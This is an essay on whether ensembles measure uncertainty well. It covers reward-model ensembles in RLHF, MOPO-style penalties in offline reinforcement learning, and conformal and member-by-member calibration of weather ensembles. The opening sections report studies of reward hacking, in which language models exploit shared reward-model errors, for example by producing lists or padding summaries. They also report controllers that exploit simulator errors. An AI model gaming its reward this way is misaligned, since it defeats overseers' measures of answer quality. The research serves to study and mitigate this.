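Reward hacking occurs when a language model gets high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of giving better answers. The score can then keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. Ensembles are the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), and two studies from 2023 tested whether they prevent overoptimisation.

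Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, replaced human judgement with a reward model with 7 billion parameters, whose score for any answer they treated as the true one. They used it to label training pairs for five much smaller reward models, which started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They then either picked the best of up to 12,500 answers or trained a language model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for high-scoring answers.

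When used to pick the best answer, ensembles raised the true score by up to about 30% compared with a single reward model, and by up to about 75% with flipped labels. With these noisy labels, optimising the plain average still caused overoptimisation, but using the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a multiple of their variance from the average, prevented it. In reinforcement learning, these two methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which removed much of the improvement.

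In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models per size for each task. On familiar summaries, the 25 largest reward models had nearly identical accuracy, at 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when each picked the best of 16 summaries, two reward models with different pretraining seeds made different choices more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed disagreed less. Disagreement grew during reinforcement learning.

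The more varied ensembles gave better results. When a single reward model selected the summaries, a larger reward model scored them above the original language model's summaries 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models from one pretraining run and to 90% with five from different runs. The larger model had learned from the same preference data as the models doing the selecting, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate language model, used as a second judge, detected more reward hacking in the reinforcement-learning runs.

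Some errors remained even in ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length when the aim was quality, and became shorter and contained fewer numbers when the aim was factual accuracy. Every ensemble member gave higher scores for these changes. Varying the pretraining seed seems to turn some shared error into individual error, which averaging reduces, but the members still share biases from the preference data.

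### Subtracting a multiple of the spread

A common defence is to optimise a cautious score, the ensemble mean minus a constant times the spread:

$$\bar{x}-k\,s.$$

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with $k=1$ and found little difference from the plain average, which usually did as well or better. Coste and colleagues subtracted the variance instead. Their constant depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

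The constant $k$ can correct a spread that is too small by the same factor everywhere, but not one whose shortfall varies between inputs. If every spread is a quarter of what it should be, $k=4$ gives the same scores as $k=1$ with the right spread.

| | Ordinary answer | Answer exploiting a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Typical error | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Score minus typical error | 2.5 | 2.0 |
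| *Spread a quarter of the error for both* | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Score minus 4 × spread | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| *Spread right for one, too small for the other* | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Score minus 1 × spread | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| Score minus 4 × spread | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Score minus 15 × spread | −4.5 | 2.0 |

In the uneven case, no positive constant puts the ordinary answer first, and a larger constant increases the exploiting answer's lead. With $k=15$ the exploiting answer gets the right cautious score, but the ordinary answer's score falls far too low. The penalty would also fail in the example with 1,000 candidates, because the underlying spread is the same for every candidate, so a large constant would only add random noise to the choice. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists calibration as a prerequisite for this kind of penalty. It also notes that ordinary preference labels discard the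 strength of a preference, since 51% and 99% agreement produce the same label.

The same penalty is common in offline reinforcement learning, where a controller has to learn from a fixed recording without trying anything in the real environment. One approach trains an ensemble to simulate the environment, then trains the controller inside the simulation. The controller can exploit the simulator's errors just as a language model exploits a reward model's. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore subtract an uncertainty estimate $u$ from the simulated reward $\hat{r}$ at every step:

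$$\tilde{r}=\hat{r}-\lambda u.$$

When a controller is trained in a simulator with $\lambda u$ subtracted from the reward at each step, its penalised return is provably never higher than its real return, provided that $u$ is at least as large as the simulator's error for every state and action and $\lambda$ is large enough to convert that error into lost reward. Under the same conditions, the trained controller does at least as well as any alternative, minus $2\lambda$ times the total $u$ expected along the alternative's simulated path, with later steps counting for less. It therefore does nearly as well as the best alternative that stays where $u$ is small.

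No practical estimate is known to satisfy the condition on $u$. Yu and colleagues use the largest noise standard deviation that any member predicts, not the disagreement between members, and recommend a larger $\lambda$ if this estimate is smaller than the error. A larger $\lambda$ can correct an estimate that is too small by the same factor everywhere. In the walking-robot simulator, the factor varied, and the spread needed multiplying by 6.6 after one step but by 31 over 100 steps. MOPO still scored higher on average than the same method without a penalty on 11 of 12 benchmark tasks. On the twelfth, a simulated hopping robot, the penalty lowered the average score from 56.0 to 23.7, although both scores varied widely between runs.

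### Penalties compared with the simulator's error

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such penalties track the simulator's true error, including when a controller exploits the simulator. The researchers trained controllers inside the simulator without a penalty and kept the five whose performance the simulator overestimated most. They replayed each simulated state and action in the true environment, which was also a physics program, and measured how far the predicted next state was from the real one. For comparison, they tested the penalties on recordings of other controllers that had not exploited the simulator.

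The table gives rank correlations between each penalty and the squared error, for a simulated running cheetah and a one-legged hopper.

| Uncertainty measure | Cheetah, other recordings | Cheetah, exploiting | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total standard deviation, including predicted noise | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two members' means | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
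| Largest predicted noise, as in MOPO | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Optimisation clearly weakened the ranking for the cheetah but hardly affected it for the hopper. The penalties were also better at detecting large prediction errors than distance from the training data. A step in the worst 10% of errors had a higher total standard deviation than one of the other steps 90% of the time. For the 10% of steps farthest from the data, this fell to 79%. This difference can be an advantage, because a controller may reach unfamiliar states where the simulator is still accurate.

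These correlations don't measure scale, which the constant has to correct. Lu and colleagues searched for the best settings on 12 tasks, and the best constant ranged from 0.21 to 39.08. Part of that range comes from using different uncertainty measures, but the best constant still ranged from 0.99 to 37.28 among the six tasks where the total standard deviation worked best. The best value also depends on the size of the rewards and the length of the simulated runs, so the range doesn't directly measure the shortfall in spread. But it does mean that a constant chosen for one task may be far off for another, and comparing constants by their real results requires the trials that offline learning is supposed to avoid.

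### Final results and the accuracy of the spread

An improvement in the final policy (the trained controller or language model) doesn't show that the ensemble's spread was right. Coste and colleagues and Yu and colleagues judged their uncertainty estimates by the final policy's results. Eisenstein and colleagues also measured agreement between reward models but did not compare spread with error. Averaging several scores, or general caution about unfamiliar answers, could have produced much of the improvement in these studies.

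The same limit applies to newer work by Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. Instead of subtracting the variance from the reward, they use it to decide how strongly to hold the language model to its original behaviour. If $\pi_0$ is the original probability of an answer, $\hat{r}$ its mean score and $\sigma^2$ the variance of its scores, the best new probability is proportional to

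$$\pi_0\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat{r}}{\beta\sigma^2}\right),$$

where the constant $\beta$ sets the overall strength. As before, $\beta$ can absorb a uniform shortfall in $\sigma^2$ but not an uneven one. For the two invented answers, the correct ratios of score to variance are 12 and 0.56. With the uneven spreads they become 12 and 125, so the method would strongly favour the exploiting answer.

Their theory rules this case out by assuming that each score equals the true reward plus Gaussian noise with mean zero and known variance, independent between answers. In a toy problem that meets these assumptions, ignoring the variance gave a 39% chance of ending up worse than the starting policy, compared with 0.15% when the method used it. For each combination of language model and reward source, they also trained 80 models with the method and 80 without it. In one combination, the variance came from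 ten reward models. The rewards of the models trained with the method varied less, as measured by another reward model that stood in for the true reward. This shows that training results were more consistent, but not that the ten reward models' variance matched their error.

*POETS* (2026) does compare an ensemble's variance with its squared error, on molecular-design tasks where a reference program gives the true score. It measures their correlation and derives the highest value that perfect calibration allows. If the errors are Gaussian and $c$ is the standard deviation of the predicted variance divided by its mean, a perfectly calibrated ensemble has a correlation of

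$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{2+3c^2}},$$

which is always below 0.58. A correlation near this limit would be good evidence of ranking. It wouldn't establish calibration, as *POETS* claims, because multiplying every variance by 0.01 would leave the correlation unchanged.

The most recent evidence, from October 2026, also concerns ranking. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts and used a larger language model as the reference judge. On 37,614 new comparisons, the variance of the five predicted probabilities averaged 0.0100 where the ensemble contradicted the judge and 0.0057 where it agreed. The median variance was 0.0029, and 91% of variances were at or below 0.02. The ensemble agreed with the judge on 92.0% of the tenth of comparisons with the lowest variance and 59.4% of the tenth with the highest. An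 error had higher variance than a correct prediction 67% of the time. A simpler measure, how close the average prediction was to 50%, did slightly better at 71%.

The average variance of 0.0067 implies a mean squared error of about 0.010. The ensemble disagreed with the judge on 24.3% of comparisons, each time missing the yes-or-no label by at least 0.5, so its actual mean squared error was at least 0.061, roughly six times the implied value. But the labels also contain noise. If the judge would reverse a preference on 40% of repeated trials, even a perfect ensemble would make large errors on it, so we don't know how far the members' spread falls short.

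Formenti and colleagues also optimised for disagreement, to find comparisons that people should label. One language model wrote an answer, and a second wrote an alternative intended to make the ensemble disagree about which was better. The first learned to avoid such disagreement. This kind of search can't be expected to find errors that all five members share, but it raised the average variance from 0.0051 to 0.0139.

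However, the ensemble made fewer errors on the new comparisons, contradicting the judge on 19.4% of them, compared with 34.3% before training. High variance still helped to find errors, since the ensemble was wrong on 29.7% of the new comparisons above a fixed variance threshold. But the error rate above the same threshold was roughly 44% before training, so a given level of disagreement within the ensemble corresponded to fewer errors after training.

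## Widening the spread to match the error

If an ensemble's spread is too small, an engineer can multiply it by a constant. For example, if the spread–error ratio on held-out data is 0.25, multiplying every spread by 4 brings the ratio to one on those data. This does not change the ensemble mean, its errors, or the ranking of inputs by spread. Choosing the constant requires only a set of labelled cases that the members did not train on. Temperature scaling is the nearest equivalent for classifiers.

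The right factor depends on whether the goal is to match the mean squared error or to get the right coverage. Multiplying by the inverse of the spread–error ratio matches the spread to the mean squared error, but makes most intervals too wide when the errors are heavy-tailed. For coverage, an engineer can fit the factor to coverage directly, without assuming Gaussian errors.

### Split-conformal prediction

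Split-conformal prediction sets some labelled cases aside for calibration and uses them to find the factor. For a target coverage of $1-\alpha$ and $m$ calibration cases, the steps are:

1. Train the ensemble without the calibration cases.
2. For each calibration case, divide the absolute error of the ensemble mean by the spread, which gives a score $a_i=|y_i-\bar{x}_i|/s_i$.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil(m+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $q$.
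4. For each new input, report the interval from $\bar{x}-qs$ to $\bar{x}+qs$.

Suppose nine past days give scores of 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.2, 2.9, 3.5, 4.6 and 7.0. For 70% coverage, the factor is the seventh score, 3.5, because $10\times0.7=7$. For 90% coverage, it is the ninth score, 7.0. If the errors were Gaussian, a factor of 3.5 at 70% would imply only 5.6 at 90%, so each level of coverage needs its own factor here. Nine days are too few for a 95% interval, because $10\times0.95=9.5$ rounds up to 10 and there is no tenth score.

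If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ positions in the combined order. The probability that it is no larger than $q$ is therefore at least $1-\alpha$ and, if no scores are tied, less than $1-\alpha+1/(m+1)$. These bounds hold for any distribution of errors and any ensemble. If the spread is unrelated to the error, the intervals are wide, but their coverage is still at least $1-\alpha$.

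The guarantee holds on average over new cases, so coverage can still be too low for one kind of input and too high for another. It also requires the cases to be exchangeable as whole units. In *Conformalized Quantum DeepONet Ensembles*, Matlia, Moya and Lin (2026) calibrate ensembles whose members each predict an entire curve, such as a power system's response over time. Because neighbouring points on a curve depend on one another, Matlia, Moya and Lin treat each curve as one unit and guarantee the expected fraction of its points that the intervals cover. In the robot recordings of *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, the unit is a 20-second episode. Keeping the upper limit on coverage within ten percentage points of the target takes at least nine calibration episodes, however many time steps they contain.

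### A factor fitted before the shift

The conformal intervals in the image-regression benchmark lost coverage because distribution shift breaks the exchangeability between calibration cases and new ones. Suppose an ensemble's spread must be multiplied by 1.5 to match its error on familiar data and by 5 on shifted data. After rescaling by 1.5, its standard deviation on shifted data is $1.5/5=0.3$ of what it should be. With Gaussian errors, intervals of one standard deviation then cover $2\Phi(0.3)-1$, or 24%, of the true values instead of 68%, and intervals of two standard deviations cover 45% instead of 95%. Without rescaling, the one-standard-deviation intervals would have covered 16%. Rescaling helps slightly, but a user who sees good calibration on familiar data could easily conclude that it had solved the problem.

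The required factor can also change within a single dataset. For the robot simulator's released checkpoint, Singh found that the factor kept growing with run length, from 6.6 at one step to 42 over 368 steps. If the errors were Gaussian, the one-step factor would give coverage of about 12% on the longest runs. The factor of 42 would make one-step intervals more than six times too wide.

Singh therefore fitted a separate factor for each horizon on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for every episode. Coverage at one standard deviation came within ten points of the target at every horizon. At two standard deviations and 100 steps, coverage was 84% instead of 95% because the errors had heavy tails. A multiplier fitted at one standard deviation changes the width of the error distribution but not its shape. The continuous ranked probability score still improved, from 0.66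 to 0.58. The checkpoint may have been trained on these ten episodes, in which case the conformal guarantee would not extend to new ones.

Singh used his own retrained models to test the multipliers on unseen episodes. He scored each multiplier separately on each held-out unit at each horizon, which gave 180 cells. The rescaled spread was calibrated in only 72 of them, so rescaling failed by a rule he had fixed beforehand. Yet pooled coverage over 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly on target. Errors within one unit rise and fall together, so coverage would vary between cells even if the average factor were right. But the pooled figure is right because some runs have too much coverage and others too little, so it is little help to a user who needs reliable intervals for one particular run.

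### Updating the width as outcomes arrive

A weather service learns the outcome of each forecast within days, so it can keep correcting its intervals instead of relying on one old calibration set. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) tested this on ensembles from GenCast (52 or 56 members), NeuralGCM (51 members) and AIFS-ENS (25 members). AIFS-ENS is a European Centre model trained to minimise the continuous ranked probability score.

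Their method starts with an interval from the ensemble's own percentiles (the 5th and 95th for 90% coverage) and adds padding $c_t$ at both ends. If the forecast made on day $t$ covers $\tau$ days ahead, its outcome first affects the padding on day $t+\tau$:

$$c_{t+\tau}=c_{t+\tau-1}+\eta\,(\text{err}_t-\alpha),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the step size. For 90% intervals, a miss widens the padding by $0.9\eta$ and a hit narrows it by $0.1\eta$. The padding therefore stays level only when there are nine hits for every miss. Adding up $T$ updates gives

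$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t=\alpha+\frac{c_{T+\tau}-c_\tau}{\eta T}.$$

If the step size is 0.1 °C and the padding grows by 1 °C over 1,000 forecasts, the miss rate is 11% instead of 10%. If the outcomes and the ensemble's percentiles are bounded, the padding is bounded too, so this difference shrinks towards zero as the number of forecasts grows. The proof doesn't require exchangeability, so it holds even while the climate or the season changes.

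Asch and colleagues ran a version that adjusts the coverage level instead of the padding in degrees, so one step size of 0.01 suits every climate. They used 2021 for the initial calibration and 2022 to 2024 for testing, with a separate correction for each location, variable and lead time. The original intervals covered too few outcomes for most combinations of model, variable and target. The correction improved coverage at the vast majority of locations for five-day forecasts with a 90% target. Average coverage came within one percentage point of the target within days, and within a tenth of a point after about a month. The continuous ranked probability score hardly changed, so the better coverage did not come from needlessly wide intervals. The AIFS-ENS results are not strictly a test on new data, because the model's final training data included weather from 2021 to 2023.

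GenCast's coverage for temperature was particularly low over the Andes and India, even though its spread–error ratio is usually close to one. The three models were weak in different regions, which a global average would not show.

We can infer little about any particular forecast from such a guarantee. A program that gave an infinitely wide interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would have exactly 90% coverage. The guarantee also doesn't apply to extreme weather considered separately, where coverage still fell clearly short after the correction, especially for heavy precipitation. The method also needs a steady supply of outcomes, so a hospital that rarely learns a patient's true bone density can't use it to update its intervals.

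### A ratio of one with the wrong forecasts

Even when rescaling brings the spread–error ratio to one on the right data, the forecasts can still have a systematic fault. Dirkson and Buehner trace this to ensembles whose members vary too much or too little over time. Without a constant bias, the ratio is one when the difference between the members' variance $v_x$ and the truth's variance $v_y$ is twice the difference between the two covariances (member with member, and member with truth). If $r_{xx}$ is the correlation between two members and $r_{xy}$ the correlation between a member and the truth, this condition becomes

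$$v_x-v_y=2\left(r_{xx}v_x-r_{xy}\sqrt{v_xv_y}\right).$$

If the members and the truth are exchangeable, both sides are zero. But the two sides can also be equal but nonzero, because an error in the members' variance can offset an error in their correlations.

For example, suppose the truth has a variance of 1, each member has a variance of 1.44, and the correlation between member and truth is 0.80. To meet the condition, the members must then have a correlation of 0.819 with each other. In a large ensemble, the squared spread is $1.44\times(1-0.819)=0.26$. The mean squared error is the truth's variance plus the ensemble mean's variance, minus twice their covariance, which is $1+1.18-1.92=0.26$. Spread and RMSE are both 0.51, so the ensemble passes the test.

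The widened ensemble's forecasts are still too extreme. The ensemble mean has a variance of 1.18 and a covariance of 0.96 with the truth, so on average the truth departs from normal by only $0.96/1.18=0.81$ times as much as the forecast. When the ensemble mean is 2 above normal, the truth averages 1.63 above. If everything is Gaussian, the truth then falls below the one-standard-deviation interval 38% of the time and above it 3% of the time, instead of 16% each. When the forecast is near normal, the same interval is slightly too wide and contains the truth 72% of the time instead of 68%.

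Multiplying the spread can't correct this. Dirkson and Buehner use a method called member-by-member calibration, which scales the ensemble mean and the members' deviations from it separately:

$$x_i^*=a\bar{x}+b(x_i-\bar{x}).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to past outcomes, with $a=0.81$ and $b=0.92$ in this example. The error falls to 0.47, so the spread must fall too, even though the original ratio was exactly one.

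### Rank histograms and three separate statistics

Forecasters often check an ensemble's spread with a rank histogram. They sort the members of each forecast and record where the truth falls among them. With five members there are six positions, from below all five to above all five. If members and truth are exchangeable, every position is equally likely, and over many forecasts the histogram is flat. A U shape means the truth too often falls outside the ensemble or near its edge, which forecasters usually interpret as too little spread. A dome suggests too much spread, and a slope suggests bias.

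The histogram for the example above would also be flat. The truth's position among the members depends only on how far it and the members lie from the ensemble mean. For jointly Gaussian variables with no bias and a ratio of one, these distances have the same joint distribution as in an exchangeable ensemble. The problem is that the error depends on the ensemble mean, which the histogram ignores. Forecasts well above normal are usually too high and those well below normal too low, and the two cancel in the total count. Separate histograms for high, middling and low forecasts would show this.

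Dirkson and Buehner found a similar case in the Canadian weather service's 20-member ensemble. They examined five-day summer temperature forecasts at a pressure of 925 hectopascals, less than a kilometre above sea level. Over the southeastern United States, the members usually varied considerably more over time than the service's best estimate of the actual weather. After the researchers removed the constant bias, the spread matched the error and the rank histogram was nearly flat, but the ensemble still overestimated the probability of unusually warm conditions. The test covered only two months, but it shows that the cancellation can occur in practice.

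They propose checking three differences instead: between the long-run means of the members and the truth, between their variances, and between the two correlations, $r_{xx}-r_{xy}$. All three should be zero. In the example above they are 0, 0.44 and 0.02, so the variance difference reveals the fault.

The distinction matters most when widening would make the forecasts worse. Dirkson and Buehner revisit a case from earlier studies in which each member has a variance of 4, the truth has a variance of 1, and both correlations are 0.9. The table gives the results for a very large ensemble.

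| Version | RMSE | Spread | Ratio | Variance difference | Correlation difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Random noise added to each member | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.6 | −0.06 |
| Each member's departure from normal halved | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The original ensemble looks overconfident because every member exaggerates departures from normal. Adding noise brings the ratio to one, so the error bars are the right size, but the forecasts remain unnecessarily poor. Halving the departures reduces the error by two thirds, and the right spread is then half the original.

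The opposite fault, too little variance, is likely when a network extrapolates. If its predictions stay near the edge of the training range, the truth will be more extreme than the members' predictions. The ensemble mean may then need correcting as well as the spread, but a factor fitted to the ratio would leave the mean unchanged.

### Averages that hide a shortfall

A pooled ratio can also equal one because too much spread on some inputs offsets too little on others. In the example below, half the inputs are familiar and half are shifted, the errors are Gaussian within each group, and the spread includes the correction for ensemble size.

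| Inputs | RMSE | Spread | Ratio | Coverage, ±1 s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 95% |
| Shifted | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 38% |
| All | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.0 | 67% |

The pooled ratio and the pooled coverage both look right, although the ensemble is badly calibrated on every input. If group $g$ makes up a fraction $w_g$ of the inputs and has mean squared error $M_g$ and ratio $R_g$, the pooled ratio satisfies

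$$R^2=\frac{\sum_g w_gM_gR_g^2}{\sum_g w_gM_g}.$$

Each group therefore counts in proportion to its share of the total squared error. Here the familiar inputs have a weight of 0.2 and the shifted ones 0.8, which gives $0.2\times4+0.8\times0.25=1$. If the shifted share of inputs rose from 50% to 80%, the pooled ratio would drop to 0.69, even if the ensemble's behavior on each kind of input had not changed.

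A factor fitted to pooled data can create this problem. It brings the overall ratio to one by making the intervals too wide where the members were nearly right and leaving them too narrow where the members shared a large error. *Flow dependent ensemble spread in seasonal forecasts of the boreal winter extratropics* reports a milder version in a 110-year set of retrospective forecasts. For two large-scale pressure patterns, there was a good overall relation between spread and expected error, but slightly too little spread in the negative phases.

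The remedy is to report the ratio separately for each degree of shift, with the number of independent cases in each group. The groups should depend on something known at prediction time, such as the hospital, the amount of compression, the number of simulated steps or the distance from the training data. With 250 independent Gaussian cases in five equal groups, each ratio has a relative standard error of about 10%, small enough to reveal a spread half as large as it should be.

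Grouping cases by their outcome is misleading because it selects those in which the forecast missed in a particular direction. If the mean of a large, perfectly calibrated ensemble accounts for 80% of the truth's variance, the ensemble's 90% intervals would cover only about 78% of the outcomes in the top 5%. Asch and colleagues define extremes by the actual weather, so part of the shortfall they found for extremes would occur even in a perfectly calibrated ensemble. Grouping cases by a high forecast probability of extreme weather would avoid this effect.

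### Keeping the information in a varying spread

Multiplying every spread by the same factor preserves their relative differences, but more flexible corrections can remove them. One standard method, ensemble model output statistics, fits a Gaussian forecast with mean $a+b\bar{x}$ and variance $c+ds^2$, choosing the four constants from past forecasts. If the spread predicted the error poorly in those forecasts, the fitted $d$ may be near zero. Every forecast then gets almost the same variance, which can be right on average but doesn't show which days are unusually uncertain.

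Hopson reports such a trade-off in *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014), which examines temperature forecasts for the western United States and flow forecasts for the Brahmaputra River. Statistical correction could make the relation between spread and error as reliable as in a perfect ensemble, but in doing so it lost the potential information in the varying spread. But in an earlier conference abstract on the same kinds of forecasts, *Verifying and Postprocesing the Ensemble Spread-Error Relationship* (2013), Hopson, Knievel and colleagues described corrected forecasts that were reliable and still had an informative spread. Their correction predicted quantiles separately and could use the ensemble's spread as an input, so the loss probably depends on the method and the data.

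Hopson recommends checking whether the spread varies enough between forecasts to justify running an ensemble, and how close the correlation between spread and error comes to the highest value that this variation allows. For a spread that varies by 20% around its mean, that limit is only 0.25, so a measured correlation of 0.20 would be good. Hopson (2014), in *Ensemble Forecasts with Useful Skill-Spread Relationships for African meningitis and Asia Streamflow*, adds that in practice the spread often varies too little to be useful, whether or not the ensemble is calibrated. A fixed error bar based on past errors would then work almost as well as the ensemble spread.

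Rescaling is still useful when a user needs error bars and has labelled cases from the conditions of use. Even a few such cases can be more useful than a large set of familiar ones. In the earlier example, the familiar data gave a factor of 1.5 when 5 was needed. Fifty independent shifted cases with Gaussian errors would usually give a factor between about 4 and 6, which would bring one-standard-deviation coverage to between 58% and 77%, compared with 24% for the factor of 1.5. If the required factor differs greatly between groups, each group needs its own. Where the spread falls as the error rises, as it did for some compressed carbon crystals, an interval based on the size of recent errors is better than any multiple of the spread.
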